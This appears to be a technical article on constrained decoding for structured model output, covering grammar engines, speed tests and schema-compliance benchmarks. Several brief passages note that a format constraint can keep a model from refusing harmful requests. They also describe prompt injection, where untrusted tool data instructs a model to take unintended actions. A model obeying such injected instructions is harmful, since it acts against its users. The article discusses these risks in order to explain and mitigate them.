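# Structured output and constrained decoding: reliability gains and security costs

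## What is structured output, and why do developers want it?

Structured output is text from a language model that follows a format a computer program can parse, such as a record with fixed fields. Developers want it when a program will use the model's answer, for example to store customer details in a database or book a flight. The most reliable way to get it is constrained decoding, in which the software running the model blocks every continuation that would break the format. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes structured outputs as one of the tools developers use most.

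Constrained decoding also creates security risks. A model that can only produce output in a required format may be unable to decline a harmful request, and the format specification is another input that an attacker can try to control.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

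p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is a setting called temperature: a low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it out. In a step called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Every token requires a new pass through the model, and Goedecke (2026) points out in *Jev means structured output is interesting again* that this includes the brackets and quotation marks.

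This procedure does not check whether the output follows a format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a curly bracket, which an unconstrained model can produce at any point, even where it makes the output unreadable to a program. Training makes such errors rare, but they become more likely as the output gets longer. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the format, a 300-token output would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one break. Setting the temperature close to zero removes the randomness, but errors can still occur because the highest-scoring token may be wrong.

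### A schema and three outputs

The most common format is JSON, a notation that writes data as pairs of names and values inside curly brackets. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and value types an output must have. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a documentation page, uses the case of a sales email: John Smith is interested in a company's Enterprise plan and would like a demonstration. A cut-down schema for that email could look like this:

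```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": { "type": "string" },
    "demo_requested": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["name", "demo_requested"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The output must have a name, which is text, and an entry for whether the customer wants a demonstration, which is either true or false. The last line forbids any other field. This output is valid:

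```json
{ "name": "John Smith", "demo_requested": true }
```

This one is not:

```text
Here is the contact you asked for: { "name": "John Smith", "demo_requested": true
```

A person would hardly notice the two faults in this output, but either one would prevent a JSON parser, the routine that turns the text into data, from returning any of the record. The parser stops at the first letter because no JSON value can begin with a capital H. Without the opening sentence, it would stop at the end, where the closing bracket is missing.

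The second invalid output is harder to catch:

```json
{ "full_name": "John Smith", "demo_requested": "yes" }
```

This is valid JSON, so the parser accepts it. But the program then looks for a field called "name" and finds none. The other field holds text where the program needs true or false, and this error may go unnoticed. Several widely used programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so a "no" in that field would also count as a request for a demonstration.

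In both failures, the output is invalid, meaning that it doesn't conform to the format. Valid output can still be incorrect. If the model had returned John Smith's name with "demo_requested" set to false, the output would have been valid but wrong, and a schema check would not have detected the error. OpenAI warns that a model can still make mistakes inside the values, such as getting a step of an equation wrong. In *Mastering Controlled Generation with Gemini 1.5*, Google's announcement of a similar feature, Liu and Koo (2024) describe a less obvious problem, which is that the model may make up a value from its training data if the prompt lacks the information for a required field. They recommend allowing the field to be empty.

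Goedecke makes the same point about Jev, a model announced in September 2026 that produces only structured output and picks its answers from choices the caller supplies. Jev's developers claim that it is immune from hallucination (the invention of facts). Goedecke thinks this is a semantic dodge, since Jev can still pick "red" as the colour of the sky. Given the schema above, I think he is right, because a model limited to a short list of permitted answers can still pick a wrong one.

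### From prompting to enforcement

Developers first tried to get structured output by asking for it in the prompt. They specified JSON with certain fields, perhaps with a few examples, but had no guarantee that the model would comply. In autumn 2023, Liu, Liu and colleagues surveyed 51 professionals at one large technology company, all with experience of writing prompts, for *We Need Structured Output* (2024). They collected 134 cases in which respondents wanted to constrain a model's output. Respondents wanted a particular format or template in about 26% of the cases, JSON with a particular schema in 16%, and a choice from a fixed list in 24%.

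In a typical complaint, a developer doing classification wanted only the word "Positive" but also got an explanation, which the parser couldn't handle. The researchers attribute this to chat models being trained to be conversational and give rich detail. The survey asked only for cases where constraints would help, so it can't show how often developers need them, and its sample of 51 volunteers from one company is small and narrow. Still, the complaints are specific, and they match the faults that Anthropic lists for its own models when output structure isn't enforced, such as missing fields and inconsistent data types.

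Developers then turned to parsing and retrying, in which the program tries to read the output and, if that fails, repairs it or sends the request again. Respondents to the survey by Liu and colleagues described requesting several responses and going through them until one worked, and one estimated that a guaranteed format could save dozens of hours a week. Libraries soon automated this routine. *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the output parsers of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and Guardrails, which lets a developer specify the structure, the checks and the corrective action to take when a check fails. Retrying improves reliability but adds requests. If four answers in five are valid and attempts are independent, a program needs 1.25 attempts on average to get a valid answer, and one request in 125 still fails after three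 attempts.

Providers then moved part of the work into the model and its interface. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling. Developers described a function with a schema, and two models trained for the feature returned JSON to match it. In November OpenAI added JSON mode, which *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023) covered from the company's developer conference. OpenAI promised that JSON mode would produce syntactically correct JSON, which would rule out the output with the stray sentence above but not the one with the misnamed field. The programmer Simon Willison later wrote in a weblog note that, in his experience, both features usually worked but neither guaranteed even valid JSON. He had still been defining functions he never meant to run, just to get data in the shape he wanted.

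Schema enforcement closed the gap by applying constrained decoding to the developer's own schema. Open-source projects did this first. Willison names jsonformer and the grammar feature of llama.cpp, which both work on models that anyone can download and run. On 14 May 2024, Virtualization Review (2024) reported that Google would open a preview of "controlled generation" later that month, and by 11 June Camden (2024) was demonstrating schemas with the Pro version of Gemini in *Using JSON Schema with Google Gemini*. OpenAI followed on 6 August with the best-known commercial version, and reported perfect conformity on its own tests. Google extended its feature to the cheaper Flash version in September. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta on 14 November 2025, and the feature became generally available on 4 February 2026.

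Enforcement has not replaced the older methods. Anthropic's system does not enforce numerical limits such as a minimum value, so some of Anthropic's software libraries remove the limit from the schema, mention it in the field's description, and check the answer afterwards. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, also describes an approach in which the program validates the model's JSON after generation, returns a named error, and lets the model fix the JSON.

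### When the output is a command

Format matters more when the output is an instruction to act. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment system. A tool call is structured output that consists of the tool's name and a JSON object with the arguments. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a request to email Anya about coffee becomes a call to a function named send_email, with fields for the recipient and the body.

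As Willison explained when the feature appeared, the developer's code runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which continues from there. A fault in one call can therefore spoil everything after it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives an example in which the model returns the text "2" where the function needs the number 2, and the function breaks. Willison saw another example at an OpenAI demonstration in 2024, where a model querying a database used an operator that the developer had not defined, and switching on schema enforcement fixed the problem.

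Enforcement prevents malformed calls but not mistaken ones. A malformed call often just crashes, while a well-formed one can send an email to the wrong person. OpenAI warned of part of this danger at the start, in its 2023 announcement. It cited a proof-of-concept attack in which untrusted data from one tool contained instructions for the model to take unintended actions, a technique now known as prompt injection. OpenAI advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask the user before any action with real-world impact.

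The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, has similar rules. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the server that runs a tool to validate all inputs, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Tools can carry labels describing their behaviour, which help applications decide when to ask for approval. A tool without labels is assumed to be able to change things (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

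Agents also widen the gap between how people judge models and how software uses them. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) observes that leaderboards and human preferences come from chat, while software uses the same models through structured output. How a model behaves in chat is therefore incomplete evidence of how it will behave inside a program.

### Who writes the schema

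The developer usually writes the schema. OpenAI's software libraries can automatically convert an ordinary data type declared in code into a schema. "Developer" is a loose term here, since anyone with an account and access to the programming interface can send their own schema.

End users can define the output format too. Liu and colleagues built a prototype called ConstraintMaker, in which a user picks "JSON object" or "multiple choice" from a menu and the tool turns the choice into a pattern that the decoding software enforces. About two in five respondents to their survey were not software engineers, which suggests that such a tool could interest people other than programmers. Users may also shape a schema without seeing it. Anthropic accepts schemas that code builds while an application is running, so an application that lets customers name the columns they want from their invoices could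 put the customers' words directly into the schema.

The third possible author of a schema is the maker of a connected tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, the application fetches each tool's input schema from the tool's server, and the list of tools may change over time. If the application submits that schema for strict enforcement, an outside party has set the limits on what the model can write in that call. Applications that follow the protocol should distrust a tool's behaviour labels unless they come from a trusted server.

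### Safety training and refusals

Providers also give their models safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. To measure how often this training fails, researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and judge each reply. The harmful-response rate is the share of those requests that the model answers with harmful content, so 12 such answers to 200 requests make a rate of 6%. Papers usually call it the attack success rate. It depends on the choice of requests and on the judge. The harmful-response rate and the refusal rate don't always add up to 100%, because a garbled or empty reply is neither harmful nor a refusal. A model generates a refusal token by token, like any other text, and usually starts with a phrase like "I'm sorry", which is not a valid start to an answer under the contact schema above.

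## How does constrained decoding force a model to follow a format?

Constrained decoding enforces a format without changing the model. The model scores the possible next tokens as usual, and a separate program, the grammar engine, works out which tokens could still lead to valid output. The software then samples only from those tokens.

### One token at a time

Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which strings are valid. If its two fields come in a fixed order with no optional spaces, the contact record for John Smith needs three rules:

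```text
record   →  '{"name":' string ',"demo_requested":' boolean '}'
string   →  '"' characters '"'
boolean  →  'true' | 'false'
```

Text in single quotation marks appears literally in the output, and the vertical bar means "or". The software then repeats five steps for every token:

1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine looks at the parser state, its record of how far the text has got through the grammar, and computes the mask, which marks each token as allowed or blocked.
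3. The software sets the scores of the blocked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws one token.
5. The engine updates the parser state with the new token.

Setting a blocked token's score to zero would still leave it some probability, because the exponential of zero is 1. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026), a paper on an engine for generating database queries, assumes a hard mask in its proof that output stays valid, since lowering an invalid token's score still leaves it some chance of being chosen.

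A token is allowed if the text can still become valid after it is added. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) states this condition formally. Let x be the text so far and L the set of all strings that the grammar permits. Token v is allowed if there is some further text y such that the string xvy is in L. The mask allows the stop token, which ends the output, only if x is already in L, so the model cannot stop before the closing bracket in the contact record.

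The decoder has to check whether the text so far could still become a valid string. An early design for GRID instead checked whether each sequence of tokens was already a valid string. Arjmandi points out that such an engine would block every token at the first step, because no single token is a whole query.

The mask allows many more tokens at some steps than at others. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this freedom in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step and adding up the results. A step with one allowed token counts for 0 bits, and a step with four counts for 2. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an unconstrained step counts for about 17 bits. In the contact record, nearly all the bits come from the customer's name rather than the field names.

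### What masking does to the probabilities

The masking and rescaling steps amount to one formula:

q(v) = p(v) · 1[v allowed] / Z

p(v) is the probability of token v before masking, and q(v) is its probability afterwards. 1[v allowed] equals 1 if the mask allows v and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens before masking.

Suppose a program asks a model for the total on an invoice that doesn't list one. The model's most likely first token is "There", the start of "There is no total". The table shows the first-token probabilities with no mask, with a mask that allows only digits, and with a mask that allows digits and null, the JSON value for missing data.

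| First token | Before masking | Digits only | Digits or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "1" | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| "4" | 0.03 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| "null" | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |

With only digits allowed, Z is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.08 turns 0.05 into 0.625 and 0.03 into 0.375. The model now always gives a number, although without the mask it had a 90% chance of starting to write that there was no total. The program receives a valid value and no sign that the model was very unlikely to produce a number. Z contains that information, because a value of 0.08 means the mask removed 92% of the probability.

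Allowing null helps less than one might expect. Z rises to 0.10 and null gets 0.20, so the model still invents a number four times in five. The formula divides every allowed probability by the same Z, which keeps the allowed tokens in the same proportion to each other, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, note. The 0.90 that belonged to "There" does not move to the token closest in meaning. (Over a whole output, these step-by-step corrections can also distort how likely each valid answer is.)

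The remedy is to change the probabilities before masking. A mask gives the model no information about the format, because the model's only input is the prompt and the tokens already chosen. If the prompt describes the schema and defines null as a missing total, the model can use this when it computes its scores. Suppose the description raises null to 0.60 and leaves "There" at 0.35, "1" at 0.03 and "4" at 0.02. Z is then 0.65, and after masking null has a probability of about 0.92. Google's advice to let a required field be empty therefore works best when the prompt also specifies when to leave it empty.

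### Finite-state machines

To compute a mask, the engine must track the text's current position in the format. A finite-state machine is enough for simple formats. It has a finite set of states, a start state, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next character, and a set of accepting states in which the text may end. Every regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, corresponds to such a machine.

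*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the Outlines library, gives an example with a finite-state machine for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is blocked. If the model draws ".2", the number can't take another decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. If it draws "1" instead, everything except "A" stays available.

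*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state in the machine as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and as dead otherwise. A token is valid only if it takes the machine to a live state. Without this rule, the engine could allow a token that fits the format so far but leads, a few steps later, to a point where no valid continuation exists.

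The obvious way to find the valid tokens is to test the whole vocabulary at every step. Willard and Louf compared their method with the Guidance library, which at the time tested all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens this way and also matched the text again from the beginning for each new token. Repeating the match takes longer as the output grows. Arjmandi measured a 2023 system whose overhead per token rose by about 1.19 ms with each position, so it would exceed a second by the thousandth token.

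Willard and Louf's method does this work before generation. It runs every token through the machine from every state and stores the valid tokens for each state in a table. During generation, the engine only has to track the current state and look up its entry. On average, the lookup time doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, but the table uses memory and takes time to build.

### Nested formats and parsers

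A JSON list can contain other lists, nested to any depth. A finite-state machine cannot track this nesting because it would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets. A regular expression can therefore describe the contact record, which has a fixed depth, but not JSON in general.

Nested formats need a context-free grammar, in which rules can refer to other rules and to themselves. To follow the grammar, the decoder uses a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the finite set of states. When the text enters a nested part, the automaton saves where to return on top of the stack, and it removes that entry when the part ends. After `[[1,2],[3`, two lists are open, so the model has to write two closing brackets before it can stop.

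A complete table of masks is impossible because the stack can grow without limit, which leaves infinitely many situations to prepare for. Some grammars also allow several readings of the same text. XGrammar, an engine by Dong and colleagues, handles this by keeping one stack for each reading and allowing any token that at least one stack accepts.

Several newer engines use Earley parsing, a method from 1970 that can handle any context-free grammar. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains it using the image of a bookmark. The parser keeps a list of rules that might apply, each with a bookmark between the part already matched and the part still to be matched. It adds rules that could begin at the current position, moves a bookmark forward when the next character fits, and, when a rule is complete, moves the bookmark in every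 rule that needed it next. The list can become long, so Sun and colleagues' engine, Formatron, deletes entries that can no longer contribute to any parse. They report that it runs up to twice as fast as earlier engines.

GRID instead uses LR parsers, which are common in programming-language tools. They use a single stack and handle a narrower class of grammars, though that class still covers the main SQL dialects. LR parsers are useful for masking because they detect an error at the first symbol that could not appear at that point in any valid text.

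### Why tokens and grammar symbols don't line up

A grammar for a data format or programming language works with symbols such as keywords, numbers, strings and commas, but a model's tokens often begin or end in the middle of these symbols. In Arjmandi's example, the keyword SELECT is split into "sel" and "ect". Sun and colleagues show a quoted string, "I am Van", split into two tokens, one containing the opening quotation mark and the words I am, the other containing Van and the closing mark. An engine that blocked such fragments would rule out many valid outputs.

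Tokens that extend past the end of a symbol are harder to check. Many vocabularies have a single token for a closing quotation mark followed by a comma. After John Smith's name in the contact record, this token is valid because another field follows. If the name were the last field, the token would be invalid because a closing curly bracket would have to come after the quotation mark. The text is at the same point inside a string in both cases, so the engine must check the stack, which records the structure around the string.

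Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, solve this with a table built in advance. Parsers usually start with a lexer, which groups characters into symbols. The table lists the symbol sequences that each token could produce from each lexer state. In their toy example, the symbol B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. At the start of the output, the token "aba" completes a B and begins a new symbol that could become either B or C. If the grammar requires a C after every B, "aba" is allowed, but the engine must block "b" at the next step.

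During generation, the engine uses the parser to determine which sequences of symbols could come next, then looks up the tokens that produce them. Park and colleagues report that earlier methods either took more than a second per token or needed more than 30 minutes to prepare. Their engine, GreatGramma, prepared grammars 17.71 times faster on average than a comparable tool and took 5 to 32 ms per token. They also found errors in existing engines, such as blocking valid tokens or never finishing preparing a simple grammar.

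### Precomputation and caching

XGrammar reduces the delay by separating tokens that need the stack from tokens that don't. For each position in the grammar, it checks the whole vocabulary in advance. If a token stays within the current rule or enters a new one, its validity depends only on that position, so the engine stores the result. Only tokens that run past the end of the current rule need a check during generation. For Llama 3.1 and a general JSON grammar, Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 such tokens out of about 128,000. They reduced the number to 120 by working out in advance what text can follow each rule.

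Almost every token is valid inside a string and almost none is valid elsewhere, so the engine stores only the exceptions. This cut the memory needed for the stored answers from 160 MB to 0.46 MB. Dong and colleagues' basic parser took 65.8 ms to compute a mask, and their finished engine took 0.018 ms. Of the techniques they measured, storing the answers made by far the largest difference, cutting the time from 38.3 to 0.154 ms.

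Software can avoid most of the remaining delay by computing the mask on the CPU while the model runs on the GPU, then applying the mask just before sampling. This works because the mask depends only on the earlier tokens. In Dong and colleagues' test with an 8-billion-parameter model, enforcing a JSON schema raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 ms.

Precomputation is worthwhile when many requests use the same grammar, but agents' requests often use different ones because each may come with a different set of tools. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *XGrammar-2* with 100 requests, each with 10 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse another's complete grammar, but about 25% of the smaller parts recurred, and with 500 tools per request about 96% did. XGrammar-2 therefore stores the results for parts of grammars and shares them between requests.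 It also delays much of the preparation until generation reaches the relevant part of the grammar, a technique known as just-in-time compilation.

This shortens preparation but slows each token. On about 11,000 schemas, the new techniques cut average preparation time from 4,960 ms to 5.4 ms but raised the time per mask from 45.5 to 126.5 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second).

Parser Stack Classification (PSC) instead does nearly all its work in advance. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that, for any token, a finite-state machine can recognise all the combinations of lexer state and stack that accept it. They merge the machines for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once and selects a precomputed mask. The time per token no longer depends on vocabulary size, so it was about the same for Gemma 3 (262,000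 tokens) as for Llama 3 (128,000). The method works only with grammars that never allow two readings at once. Preparation took 28 to 53 seconds on average for a JSON schema, but up to 1.3 hours and about 250 GiB of memory for SQL.

### Comparing the engines on speed

Developers of new engines ran most of the published speed tests, using different formats and hardware. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) covers a narrower task, in which the model picks one value from a fixed list. Its method uses a trie, a tree that merges the shared beginnings of the values. The table also includes llguidance, an Earley-based engine from the Guidance project that does very little work in advance.

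| What the test covered | Who ran it | Time per mask | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas from a set of 100 examples | Dong and colleagues | XGrammar under 40 µs | – |
| Lists of 10 to 10,000 allowed values | *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* | Trie 0.65 µs, XGrammar 5–10 µs, llguidance 73–141 µs | For 10,000 values: llguidance 24 ms, XGrammar 239 ms |
| Tool calls in two formats | Li and colleagues, for XGrammar-2 | llguidance about 250 µs in one format and over 1,000 µs in the other | XGrammar-2 about 10 ms, XGrammar over 1,000 ms |
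| 1,000 JSON schemas, three vocabularies | Li and colleagues, for PSC | PSC about 2 µs, llguidance 72 µs, GreatGramma 9–26 ms, XGrammar 26–54 ms | PSC 28–53 s |

Outlines was the slowest of the well-known engines in these comparisons. When Dong and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same serving software with each engine, each token took 44.2 ms with Outlines and 6.8 ms with XGrammar. The PSC tests omitted Outlines because it was too slow for a dataset of that size.

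The figures for XGrammar on JSON schemas differ by a factor of more than 600. Differences in the test material may explain part of the gap. Dong and colleagues used a small set of examples, while the PSC tests drew on an extension of the 11,000-schema collection, where schemas range from about 20 lines to more than 200,000. A few very slow schemas can dominate an average. The PSC tests also used a later version of XGrammar with a different parser. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), by a different group, describes the overhead of XGrammar-2 as negligible for simple grammars such as those made from JSON schemas. The 26 ms figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but unusual schemas may be much slower than ordinary ones.

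For schemas that change often, preparation time matters more than the time per mask. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* argues that the time per mask dominates, because picking a value takes 5 to 10 steps, which take llguidance about 500 µs in total and the trie about 5 µs. That comparison leaves out preparation. With a new list of 10,000 values, llguidance is ready 215 ms before XGrammar but then takes about 0.135 ms longer per token, so XGrammar needs roughly 1,600 tokens to catch up. A request that picks one value from a new list therefore finishes sooner with llguidance. If thousands of requests use the same list, XGrammar or the trie is the better choice.

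PSC also has to save enough time during generation to make up for half a minute or more of preparation. Its developers put the break-even point against llguidance at 20 to 40 seconds of decoding on JSON schemas. For a single request to a model that takes 6 ms per token, the 70 µs that PSC saves on each token is about 1% of the total. The saving matters more with small models and many simultaneous requests. If one processor thread has to prepare masks for 128 requests, 72 µs each comes to about 9 ms per step.

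Arjmandi reports that GRID took a median of 3.6 to 6.7 µs per mask and increased the time per token by 1.5% when serving 32 requests at once. GRID was faster than llguidance on typical tokens, but llguidance had the most consistent times on the slowest 1% of tokens. Arjmandi works for the company that developed GRID, so independent tests would make the result more convincing. Even so, the best engines in these tests add only a few per cent to generation time for common formats, so speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid constrained decoding.

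### What the format guarantee leaves out

The mask ensures that valid output remains possible, but the model may never finish it. According to *Decode-Time Grammars*, any completed output from an exact engine follows the grammar, but generation isn't guaranteed to end and the content isn't guaranteed to make sense. Requests usually have a maximum number of tokens. Willard and Louf's algorithm stops at that limit and returns whatever text it has, which might be `{"name":"John Smi`. A JSON parser can't read that fragment, even though every token in it passed the mask. Truncation is most likely in long text fields, because almost any token is valid inside a string and the model can keep writing until it reaches the limit. A program should therefore check why generation stopped before it tries to read the output.

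The grammar may also be weaker than the schema. Li and colleagues used a script to convert 100 JSON schemas into grammars for PSC, and it failed on 11. They rewrote six of those in an equivalent form. For the other five, they could only enforce general JSON, which guarantees that the output parses but allows wrong field names and types.

Limits on length or number are a common difficulty because a simple engine needs a separate state for each repetition. A field with a maximum of 10,000 characters can therefore make the grammar very large. XGrammar-2 uses a special method for these limits, which cut average preparation time from 535 to 5 ms. Masks of this kind cannot enforce some requirements at all. Arjmandi proves this for rules about which columns of a database table a user may read, so GRID checks those rules after generation and has the model repair any violation.

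The guarantee also depends on the engine being correct. In the PSC tests, most engines handled more than 99% of the JSON samples correctly, but Formatron stopped responding on several and rejected about a third of the valid SQL queries. When an engine blocks valid tokens by mistake, the error is hard to notice because the model writes something else that the engine accepts.

Finally, a correctly formatted answer can be false. Willard and Louf asked a version of GPT-2 what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the model gave a rambling answer that put his birth around 1895. With a pattern that allowed only years beginning with 19, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

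## How much more reliable does it make a model's output?

The benefit of constrained decoding depends on the model and the schema. Small and older models gain a lot from it. Leading models tested in 2026 already produced valid output for 98% or more of simple requests without it, so they have less to gain. Many real schemas use features that constrained decoding engines don't support, so the output isn't guaranteed to match those schemas.

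### OpenAI's 2024 test

When OpenAI launched schema enforcement in August 2024, it published results from its own test on complex JSON schemas. Its new version of GPT-4o, with enforcement on, matched the schema every time. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 did so less than 40% of the time.

Two things changed in this comparison, because OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complicated schemas. The new model scored 93% without enforcement, so it accounts for more than 53 points of the improvement and the mask accounts for 7. Those 7 points still matter to a developer, because without the mask one in every 14 requests would fail.

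OpenAI supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and an output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its token limit. The perfect score is also hard to check because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number or contents of the test schemas. Since a correct mask guarantees the format of completed outputs, the score mainly shows that the software worked on the schemas OpenAI chose.

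### How many real schemas the engines support

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, built a public test from 9,558 real schemas, which they took from open-source code, service interfaces and configuration files. They compared four open-source engines and the enforcement features of OpenAI and Gemini, using three measures:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error.
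- Empirical coverage is the share for which the output was valid in the test.
- The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, so it estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

The open-source engines all ran with the same Llama model, which has only 1 billion parameters. Each had 40 seconds to prepare a grammar and another 40 to generate one output. The table gives empirical coverage for a set of function calls and three sets of schemas from GitHub.

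| Engine | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

For function calls, which usually have simple schemas, the best engine raised the share of valid outputs by 6 percentage points. For the largest schemas in the table, it tripled the share, but well over half of the outputs still failed.

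An engine poorly matched to the schemas can make output less reliable than using no engine. Outlines produced a smaller share of valid outputs than the unconstrained model on all three GitHub sets, which Geng and colleagues attribute mainly to timeouts. XGrammar accepted only 12% of the schemas for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. Its share of valid outputs there was 7%, compared with 56% for the same model without a constraint.

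OpenAI's figures, by contrast, are low because its system rejected most of the schemas. When it accepted one, the output was valid at least 92% of the time in every set reported, and 100% of the time in most of them. Gemini accepted even fewer schemas, under 1% in most sets. Both used their own, stronger models, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Geng and colleagues interpret the low acceptance rates as caution, with providers supporting only the features they can enforce reliably. When a schema is rejected, the developer at least gets an error message and can simplify it.

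Geng and colleagues ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which sorts its cases into 45 categories, mostly by feature. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 categories but let through invalid output in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and let through invalid output in one. Letting through invalid output is more dangerous than failing to compile, because the developer believes the engine is enforcing a rule when it isn't, so programs should still check the output against the schema after generation.

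Most of the researchers who created JSONSchemaBench work at Microsoft, and the project that hosts it also develops Guidance, the engine that did best overall. However, the schemas are public, so others can repeat the test, and llama.cpp came first on two of the eight sets. The results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since then. In their August 2026 tests of PSC, Li and colleagues found that a later version of XGrammar handled every JSON sample correctly, but they had left out schemas that their conversion script couldn't process, so their set was probably easier.

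### Do small models give more correct answers?

A higher share of valid outputs is most useful if more of the answers are also correct. Li and colleagues measured correctness with three very small models on 99 tasks, each with a schema and a reference answer. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The table shows the share of correct answers on the first attempt.

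| Model | No constraint | Any valid JSON | The task's own schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 55.6% | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 64.7% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 28.3% | 29.3% | 56.6% |

Enforcing only general JSON added at most one point, while enforcing the task's schema added between 3 and 28. This suggests the models could already write valid JSON but often used the wrong field names or types. The mask gives a model no new facts, so for many of the extra correct answers, the model probably had the right values without the mask but put them in the wrong structure.

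Li and colleagues also counted how often at least one of 50 sampled answers was correct. Without a constraint, Gemma, the smallest model, reached 44.4%, less than it achieved in a single attempt with the schema enforced. The other two models did better with 50 unconstrained attempts than with one constrained attempt, though a real program would also need a way to recognise the correct answer.

The gains were much smaller for database queries. When the models translated 1,034 questions into SQL, enforcing a SQL grammar raised the share of queries that returned the right result from 23.1% to 24.9% for Llama, from 21.1% to 21.2% for Qwen, and from 0.4% to 1.4% for Gemma. A general SQL grammar prevents malformed queries, but it can't stop a model from querying the wrong table. The JSON results come from 99 tasks, so each task is worth about one percentage point. Because the models had at most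 1 billion parameters, the results are good evidence that schema enforcement helps very small models, but they don't show how much it helps large ones.

NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports a larger gain on Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. The researchers generated grammars for individual commands, partly from the commands' help pages. Across 13 small models tested on 299 tasks, the average pass rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved most, from 16.7% to 59.2%. If the average weights all models equally, the other twelve gained about 10 points on average.

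This improvement comes from the mask, a separate check and a second attempt together. After the model wrote a command under the grammar, a parser checked it. If the parser found an error, the model received the error message and tried again without a constraint before the software ran the command. A cleaner test of the mask would give the unconstrained model the same check and second attempt. The result also comes from a company's test of its own system.

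*STAGE* (2026), a paper on training models to turn text into JSON, compares that training with constrained decoding. The base model, Qwen3-4B, already produced parseable JSON almost every time. Constraining its output with a grammar made more outputs conform to the schema but didn't make the values more accurate. Training raised the share of exact matches by 36 points and value accuracy by 22.

Adding the grammar to the trained model then lowered schema validity by four points. *STAGE* argues that the grammar can only remove tokens that the trained model would have got right, but this can't fully explain the drop, because a correct mask never makes a completed output invalid. Either some outputs hit the length limit, or XGrammar, the engine in this test, handled some schemas wrongly. The engine is a plausible cause because it had failed to compile 53 of the 851 test schemas in the runs with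 the untrained model.

### What StructEval measures

The widely reported results of StructEval, a benchmark published in January 2026, may not show how reliable constrained output is. StructEval tested 11 models on 18 formats and 44 kinds of task. The best models scored about 75% and open-source models about 65%, much lower than the reliability described above. Technology Networks' *Top AI Coding Tools Make Mistakes One in Four Times*, a republished university press release, presents these scores as evidence about the structured-output features of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it doesn't say that any of the models ran under a constraint.

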